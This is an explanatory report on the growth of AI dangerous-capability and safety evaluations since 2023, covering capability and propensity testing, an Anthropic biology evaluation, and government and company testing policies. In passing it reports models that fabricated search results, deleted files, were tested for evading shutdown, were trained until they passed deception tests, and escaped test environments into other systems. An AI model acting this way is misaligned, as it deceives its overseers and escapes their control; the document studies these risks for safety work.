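# The growth of dangerous-capability and safety evaluations work since 2023, and the dispute over whether there is too much of it

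## What evaluations work is, and how it differs from mitigation research

A safety evaluation, or "eval", is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, used to inform a judgement about its risk. AI companies test their own models before release, and government institutes, non-profits and start-ups test them too. Until 2023 very few of these tests concerned mass-casualty harm. By 2026 such tests filled long chapters of the documents companies publish with new models, and testing had become the job of many people in AI safety.

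Some people in the field think that too many researchers have gone into testing, and that this has drawn talent away from regulation and mitigation research. Mitigation research is meant to lower risk directly, by training models differently, blocking dangerous requests, monitoring what models do, or guarding models against theft. Others reply that the tests are still too few, too weak and too rushed for the decisions that depend on them. Both sides need to distinguish measuring risk from reducing it, which is easy for most of the work but not all of it.

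### Origins

Early in 2023 Beth Barnes, who led an evaluations project at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued that someone should work full-time on determining whether a given model could cause a catastrophe. She saw two likely reasons a developer would release such a model. The developer might wrongly believe it was safe, or might know the danger but expect a competitor to go ahead anyway. A good test would correct the mistaken belief. It could also ease the competitive pressure if companies agreed beforehand to take precautions once a model reached a stated level of ability.

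Barnes's team began by asking whether a model, given tools and extra training, could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. They tested parts of this on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. In one trial, the model had to improve the code it ran on. It searched a file, got nothing back, and made up a summary of what it had found. It also tended to delete the files on its own server. Barnes concluded that the only reason to feel safe was the model's incompetence, so questions about alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) could wait. Even in this early pitch, evaluation was meant to make time for mitigation. The modest hope was that testing might give other people about a year to do alignment research, at a point when models were very capable.

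The ARC project later became METR, an independent organisation that still does this work. In November 2026 METR (2026) judged it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research and development.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) set out the wider programme. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and policy institutes. By "extreme" they meant, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted test results to inform decisions about training, release and security, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

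### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues divided the tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as help build a biological weapon, if it or its user tried. The paper lists nine such capabilities, including cyberattack, persuasion and the ability to build new AI systems. Alignment evaluations, now more often called propensity evaluations, test what a model tends to do without anyone telling it to, such as deceive its user.

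Capability tests came first because if a model can't do something harmful, evaluators don't need to know whether it would. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, therefore describes capability evaluations in its textbook as giving upper bounds on risk. Once a model has the ability, safety depends on its users, its safeguards and its propensities, and propensities are harder to test. For example, if a model says it doesn't object to being shut down, that is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown.

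Apollo Research, a start-up that specialises in testing for deception, described one such difficulty in a comment to the US standards agency NIST. In a deception experiment, its researchers had given a model a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning. They worried that the scratchpad itself might be prompting the model to play the part of a deceiver, so they repeated the experiment without it. The two families also overlap. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* points out that most propensity tests in use depend heavily on capability. A rising deception score may therefore mean that newer models are more inclined to deceive, or only that they are better at it.

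### One evaluation from start to finish

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that came with the release, has enough detail for a reader to follow one test from start to finish.

Evaluations work starts with a threat. Anthropic, for example, imagines a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. Today that team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model that could replace the specialist would cross Anthropic's CB-2 capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company or a law requires stronger precautions, and companies set theirs out in published policies known as frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's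 lower threshold, CB-1, covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and the company already treats its recent models as having reached it. Deciding which threats to write down takes judgement. OpenAI's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, leaves the approval of threat models to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

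Because testers won't make an actual weapon, they test for a precursor, which is an ability that an attacker would need along the way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice, calls this a bottleneck assessment. If experts think a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, testers check whether the model can supply that skill. If it can't, the bottleneck remains and the risk stays low. Developers can also use a simpler method, comparing a new model's scores with those of an older model they already consider safe, or a more demanding one, simulating a long stretch of the attack.

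For CB-2, Anthropic chose the design of biological sequences as one of the precursors because many routes to a weapon involve it. The company describes skill at this task as an early indicator that is necessary but not sufficient for the threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, criticizes benchmarks because they usually show whether a model can perform a task, when evaluators need to know how that performance changes a credible path to harm.

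Then someone has to build the task. Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which already had a suitable problem. The solver receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that Dyno does not identify. The solver must predict the scores of further sequences, then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno has given the problem to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology, so a model's results can be compared with theirs. Dyno has never published the sequences, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

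The next step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most a model can do. If evaluators do this poorly, a low score is little evidence that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software and one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and ran the task eight times. In a second version, it gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports by an earlier model to learn from. For some other biology tests, the company used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have hidden the model's capabilities.

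*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, questions whether that was enough. It estimates that the human participants had between two and ten times the model's resources, and suggests that Anthropic show how the score changes with a larger budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute does something similar with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. It plots the steps completed against the tokens used. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

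Anthropic set two thresholds for the RNA task. The lower was a mean score above the 75th percentile of human participants, and the higher was a mean score above the best participant. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design. On prediction, it also passed the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human participant.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, although its RNA score suggests that it was at or near it. The company had also asked experts to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers reported few new ideas, overoptimistic plans and errors that only an expert would catch.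 The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's decision, but notes that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no third-party assessment of it.

The threat description, the precursor, the task, the elicitation and the comparison with a threshold are all measurement, and none of them makes a model safer. Risk falls only if the decision at the end leads to a precaution. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the protections it attaches to CB-1 models, including classifiers (systems that screen for dangerous content in real time), limits on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model. It also restricted access to dual-use biology more tightly than it had for weaker models, even though it had placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A company can also act without a clear result. In May 2025 Anthropic released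 Claude Opus 4 under heightened protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### Hard cases

Red-teaming can be either evaluation or mitigation. Apollo Research defines it as a type of evaluation in which people actively search for a specific capability, to show that it exists rather than how often it would appear in normal use. The biologists who rated Mythos 5.1 fit that definition well. They mostly worked with a version that had no safeguards to repair, and they produced a rating. Other red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards, so that engineers can close them. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, and lists it among its protections against biological misuse rather than among its tests. That seems right, because the search has little point apart from the repair. A study that rates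 how hard the safeguards are to break, but doesn't change them, is an evaluation.

A test written as evaluation work can also become a mitigation tool later, and it then loses its value as a measurement. This happens if, for example, one team writes a test for deception and another team trains the model until it passes. Shevlane and colleagues warned about this in 2023, comparing it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They argued that once developers train on a test, a good score no longer indicates low risk, and the good behaviour will probably not carry over to other situations. They advised developers and auditors to keep some tests private, and to fix the cause of a failure instead of the score. They also saw a slower version of the problem, in which developers merely avoid training models that fail, and the field may over time select for training methods that produce models good at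 looking safe.

Studies of how much a model helps novices look less like AI research than other evaluations do, because their subjects are people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience through 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against five in the internet group. A later pooled analysis put the benefit of AI on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help.

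Tests at a computer gave much more alarming results than the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both studies only took measurements and did not change a model. Counting the people who do this work is harder. Of the laboratory trial's twelve authors, ten work at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, and one works at METR, so a headcount of the best-known AI evaluation organizations would include only one of the twelve.

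The hardest work to classify is research in which scientists deliberately build a misaligned model, such as one with a hidden harmful aim. It is evaluation work if they use the model to see whether a test detects the aim, and mitigation if they use it to try out a training method that removes the aim. They might also just want to know how such aims arise. Shevlane and colleagues list this sort of study as one possible response to a worrying test result, separate from changing the training. The work can also add some risk of its own, and they compare the more ambitious attempts to create dangerous models to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

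Basic science results can also inform a risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as one reason to think it would probably have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. That evidence may have begun as basic science, but the report uses it as it would use an evaluation result.

### Why the boundary changes the count

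A workable rule is to call work evaluation if its result is meant to change somebody's judgement about a model, and mitigation if its result is meant to change the model or its safeguards. Studies that mainly add to understanding probably belong in a separate category.

Even with that rule, the amount of work that counts as evaluations depends heavily on how broadly the term is defined. In the Anthropic system card for Mythos 5.1, the chapters on catastrophic-risk thresholds and cyberattack run to 45 pages, and the alignment assessment, much of it propensity testing, takes up another 49. Counting only the two capability chapters leaves out more than half of the pages in all three. The chapters on harmful requests, bias and the misuse of AI agents would add 31 more. Page counts are a crude measure, and the cyber chapter includes several pages on safeguards.

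Counts of people and papers have the same problem, and it affects comparisons between the two kinds of work most. Moving the studies of deliberately misaligned models from mitigation to evaluation lowers the mitigation total and raises the evaluation total, so the ratio between them changes proportionally more than either total.

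## How governments and company policies created demand for evaluations

Much of this testing exists because a government required it or a company promised it. People arguing about evaluations often confuse three meanings of "demand": a requirement, meaning a law or published promise that nobody can satisfy without test results; a buyer who pays for the tests; and a need that nobody pays to meet.

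Support for evaluations, legal requirements to run them and funding for them have not always come together. The UK government has funded a testing institute since 2023, but no British law requires companies to submit their models for testing. An American executive order of the same year required companies to report test results but let them do the testing themselves, so it did not guarantee outside evaluators any paid work. Many people have also wanted tests without offering to pay for them. In a 2023 expert survey cited in a 2024 review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis, 98% agreed that leading developers should carry out dangerous-capability evaluations and commission outside audits. Yet the review found little financial incentive for anyone outside the companies to develop safety tests. It described METR as arguably the only reputable outside organisation auditing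 the most advanced models for anything other than alignment.

If a company can meet an evaluation requirement with its own staff, the requirement creates jobs inside that company. Evaluations that nobody pays for create no jobs, even when the need for them is serious. So people who say there are too many evaluators and people who say there are too few evaluations could both be right.

Convergence Analysis thought that the shortage of good tests was holding back legislation, because legislators could not require specific evaluations until reliable ones existed. The lack of a legal requirement probably also slowed the development of tests, because few people had a commercial reason to build them without one.

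### If-then commitments

Most of the early requirements take the form of if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are ready. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits this structure to METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the UK government, among others. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

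Karnofsky's example of a threshold involves a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Its developer may then release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model, or even store it.

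This kind of commitment is attractive because people who disagree about the risk can all sign it. Someone who expects a model with dangerous capabilities next year thinks the safeguards will arrive soon, while someone who thinks such a model is decades away, or will never come, expects to do little more than run the evaluations. They don't have to settle that disagreement first, because they have agreed to use test results to determine when the safeguards are needed.

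The agreement holds only as long as both sides would accept the test's result, and Karnofsky concedes in his paper that evaluators will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. A laboratory study with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen is more practical, but slow and expensive. Most evaluations in 2024 were much simpler, such as sets of questions about biology or chemistry. A poor score on an easy test is some reassurance, but if a model does well, the two sides will again disagree about what the score means.

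Spending more on the test doesn't always settle the argument. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was close to the kind of study Karnofsky had in mind, but it left open whether the models helped novices at all. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by requiring safeguards when a model comes near the threshold, so that nobody has to prove it has crossed. This makes the commitment safer but also gives the sceptical signatory a reason to complain, since the precautions may apply to models that are not dangerous.

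If-then commitments also created demand for mitigation. Anthropic has said that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model) had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have safeguards ready in time. A threshold gives evaluators something to measure and engineers a deadline. These policies therefore do more than move effort into testing, at least while the safeguards they require are strict enough for the deadline to matter.

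### From Bletchley to Seoul

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The participating governments signed a declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and said developers had a particular responsibility for safety testing. A smaller group of governments and leading companies also agreed that states should have a part in testing new models before and after release, especially for risks to national security. The arrangement was voluntary and set no standard that models had to meet, and a government with concerns about its test results could only raise them with the company. The agreement increased demand for evaluations mainly by giving the new government institutes testing work to do.

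The companies' own policies were more specific about what should happen after a bad result. The first versions of the three best-known policies are compared below. "Effective compute" is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Company and policy | Levels | When to test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Stronger security and misuse protections at the next level; a pause if they aren't ready |
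| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | Low, medium, high and critical, in four risk categories | After each doubling of effective compute | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", counting safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | Critical Capability Levels | After each sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | The company chooses protections case by case, and may put release or development on hold |

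These company policies required scheduled tests at several points during each model's development. OpenAI's policy also made it necessary to score a model with and without its safeguards, because release depended on the risk that remained after mitigation, while security measures depended on the risk before it. The amount of testing was bound to increase as models were trained with more computing power and companies added risk categories.

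Google DeepMind's policy was the loosest about what the company had to do if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. The company could halt deployment or development, or it could respond with "additional protocols", for which the policy's example was a more precise set of early-warning evaluations. A worrying test result could therefore lead to more testing. This is sometimes sensible, because early-warning tests are meant to be triggered before a model is dangerous, but it can also increase demand for evaluations without increasing protection.

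Each of the three companies wrote its own thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Two of the policies provided for involving the board or the wider company in important decisions, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, and the companies spoke of commissioning outside audits. Karnofsky expected the approach to eventually depend on qualified external auditors and regulation, and did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

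At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, with input from their home governments where appropriate, and check how close their models were to those thresholds. If they could not keep the risk below a threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was probably the strongest commitment that so many companies had ever signed about what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. But each company could set its own thresholds, and no government could penalise a company that missed the deadline or ignored a result.

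### The American executive order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of this a legal duty by requiring companies that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the government. According to Convergence Analysis, until the standards agency NIST had written guidelines for red-teaming, these companies had to share any test results related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and possible self-replication. They also had to describe what they had done to improve those results.

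The order only required companies to report their test results. A bad result had no automatic consequence, and the order gave the government no power to stop a release. Much of the rest of the order aimed to develop the tests that were missing. It gave NIST 270 days to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and gave the Department of Energy the same time to plan testing tools for nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. This work made the government a potential buyer of tests as well as a regulator.

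President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, along with other Biden-era directives, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. This ended the federal reporting duty within fifteen months of its creation. Testing continued because the companies still had their own frameworks and the Seoul pledge, and the US government institute survived under a new name with a narrower mission. The repeal would have made little difference to evaluators whose work depended on company policies, but people hoping for a federal testing standard had to start again.

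### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the strongest legal source of demand so far. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks they find.

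Those duties are broad, and the details come from a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter lists four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time of release.

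The code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators assess their models, unless a model is similar to another already shown to be safe or the company has searched early and in good faith and found nobody qualified. The drafters evidently thought that qualified people might be hard to find. An earlier draft of the Act, which Convergence Analysis reviewed, had already acknowledged the lack of expertise and the immaturity of third-party auditing methods. The requirement can therefore lapse because there are too few testers, leaving the need for outside testing unmet.

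Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or take it off the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can still set its own criteria for an acceptable risk under the code but, unlike under the Seoul commitments, the Commission can now have the same model tested, reach a different conclusion and act on it.

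As of 2024, developers of public-facing AI services in China had to pass a "security self-assessment" and file it in a state registry. The files aren't public, and Convergence Analysis could not establish what standard the assessments had to meet. It is therefore unclear whether they resemble safety evaluations, and the rule creates very little work for outside evaluators.

### California and New York

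California came close to a stricter law in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on model size, without enough regard to whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

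California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, it has required any developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

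The law doesn't require anyone to hire an outside evaluator, and it sets no threshold of its own. The company's framework determines what happens after a bad test result. If the company breaks its framework or makes false statements about its risks, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. This makes the company's voluntary commitments enforceable, but the company can still weaken them later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

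The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. The amended law drops the ban and closely follows California's, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, the duty to assess models and disclose the results became law after a proposal to forbid dangerous releases had failed.

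### Auditors and federal testers in 2026

Three further measures appeared in 2026, and they changed who does the checking more than what happens when a model does badly.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). The order puts security agencies in charge of a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers that take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, so a high score can lead to a government review but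 not a ban. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official writes the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory do the assessment instead. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assess. The proposal mainly concerns who pays for the tests. An evaluator paid by the developer has some reason to keep it happy. Government funding reduces that problem, but the results may stay secret.

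Two new California laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September, deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as bodies that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from that date. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that they would add a Californian set of standards before national and international ones had settled.

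As Xinhua describes them, these laws regulate the supply of auditors but don't require developers to use one. They may still increase demand, because lawmakers who later want to require audits will have a list of people qualified to do them. In the short run, registration could also shorten that list. A "covered AI audit" is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. It could consist largely of checking whether a company followed its own testing procedure, which is different from building a test for bioweapons knowledge.

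The White House accord of 29 September, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, is also about controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave in training and in use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external "auditor or evaluator" should assess them too. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

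The accord followed a run of incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, and it includes a promise to prevent this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". According to Mascellino, the text acknowledges that laws might eventually follow but creates no regulatory requirement now. The four layers also include no capability threshold or duty to hold back a model, and when there is a bad finding, the company itself repairs the problem.

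The accord initially had no deadlines, but the White House and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

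Six rich AI companies have pledged to hire safety auditors within four weeks. This is an unusual commitment, and it creates demand for organisations qualified to do the work. It is less clear what the work will involve. An auditor could test the models directly, or read the company's test reports and interview staff. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the first useful result might come much later.

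### What happens when the "then" weakens

From 2023 to 2026, companies often weakened their promises to stop after a bad test result, even as the duty to test generally became firmer. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to keep such commitments while competitors raced ahead.

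Karnofsky had anticipated the problem in the Carnegie Endowment paper, which suggested that early commitments might contain an "escape clause" releasing a company from its promise if a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause keeps the promise in force until somebody can point to a particular competitor, and the company then has to say publicly that it is using the exception. Anthropic instead withdrew its promise in advance, because of competitors in general.

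There is little sign that testing at Anthropic fell after the company dropped its promise to pause, as it should have if that promise had been the main source of demand. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published seven months later, still had long chapters on capability tests, and METR assessed the next model in November. Models that reach CB-1 also still get extra protections, though Anthropic no longer commits to stopping unilaterally if those protections aren't good enough.

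The weaker commitment changes how much depends on a test result. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready could have been delayed for months. That gave outsiders a strong reason to care how good the test was, and gave Anthropic a reason to conclude, in a doubtful case, that the model had not crossed. Without the pause, Anthropic has less to lose from reporting an unwelcome score and may report it more frankly. It also has less reason to pay for a demanding test when a cheaper one would give it something to report. The RNA result for Mythos 5.1 fits either account, since Anthropic published the high score and then gave more weight to its experts' ratings.

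The change to Anthropic's policy also affects what California can enforce. SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, so the state can penalise Anthropic for breaking its policy, but that policy no longer contains the same promise. A bad evaluation result has more force under the EU's code, because a signatory may not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable, and the Commission can overrule that judgement. The Commission has had the power to withdraw a model from the European market for only four months, and it is unclear whether it would use that power against a leading American model.

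Demand for evaluators can grow without thresholds or pauses. The White House accord contains neither, but six companies have to find an outside auditor by the end of the year. That requirement may matter more to someone looking for work as an evaluator than all the if-then commitments of 2023, though it offers much less to someone who supported testing because a failed test would stop a dangerous release.

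## Who hired and funded the new evaluators

The British government was the first to hire evaluators in large numbers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the effort to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating, and Sunak recalled that the pace had surprised even them. That year the government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. At the Bletchley summit in November, Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to continue the work. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

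By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy staff. In May 2026 the New York Times put total government backing at £360 million and the whole workforce at roughly 100, which looks low because the institute's own figure for technical staff alone is higher. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, almost two years of funding at the earlier rate, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

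### Recruiting on a civil service salary

The institute can't match AI companies' pay. It pays staff below the senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000). The New York Times reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some of them called a government "tour of duty". Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and its value was approaching $900 billion by the time he spoke to the newspaper.

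The AI Security Institute offers recruits influence. Its August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, mentions "direct lines to No. 10" and calls the institute the best place to shape both AI development and government action. This seems to attract some people who have other options. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the institute's red team, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

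People who think evaluations have drawn talent away from other safety work can find examples among the AI Security Institute's leaders. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, is an alignment researcher who came from Google DeepMind. But the institute also recruited from intelligence agencies and universities. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and would probably not have gone into mitigation research otherwise. Irving and Leung didn't necessarily give up their old subjects, since the institute lists alignment, control and safeguards among its research areas, alongside its tests of hacking and autonomy.

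The institute has also paid outsiders through a bounty programme for new tests of extreme risks and for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. METR also offered bounties for test tasks. Both programmes had closed by the time Open Philanthropy listed them in its 2025 call for proposals.

The British institute's grants have mostly been for work other than evaluations. It says it can award more than £15 million to outside researchers, which it describes as a way to speed up solutions. This includes a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists protecting critical systems from failure and preventing misuse as examples of the work supported, much of which is mitigation. Counting the institute's entire budget as spending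 on evaluations would therefore overstate the total.

### The American institute and the EU's AI Office

The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the standards agency NIST, but gave it far less money. Congress first funded it in 2024, with up to $10 million. The figure for fiscal 2026 was the same, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British budget.

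The institute had barely begun hiring when the administration changed. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, and that the cuts would gut the institute. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so such cuts hit a new organisation especially hard. By June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Slides from NIST (2025) describe CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It therefore kept its testing work, and by March 2026 it was advertising for AI experts again, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026).

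The centre hired a director in April 2026, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. The centre has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and ABC News reports that it has stopped publishing its research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives it a wide remit for a body with $10 million. It is to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, and help other agencies develop methods. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

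Hardly anyone in Congress seems to oppose the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed amendments to authorise $100 million and lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody could yet say how much money or how many experts the centre needed. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre.

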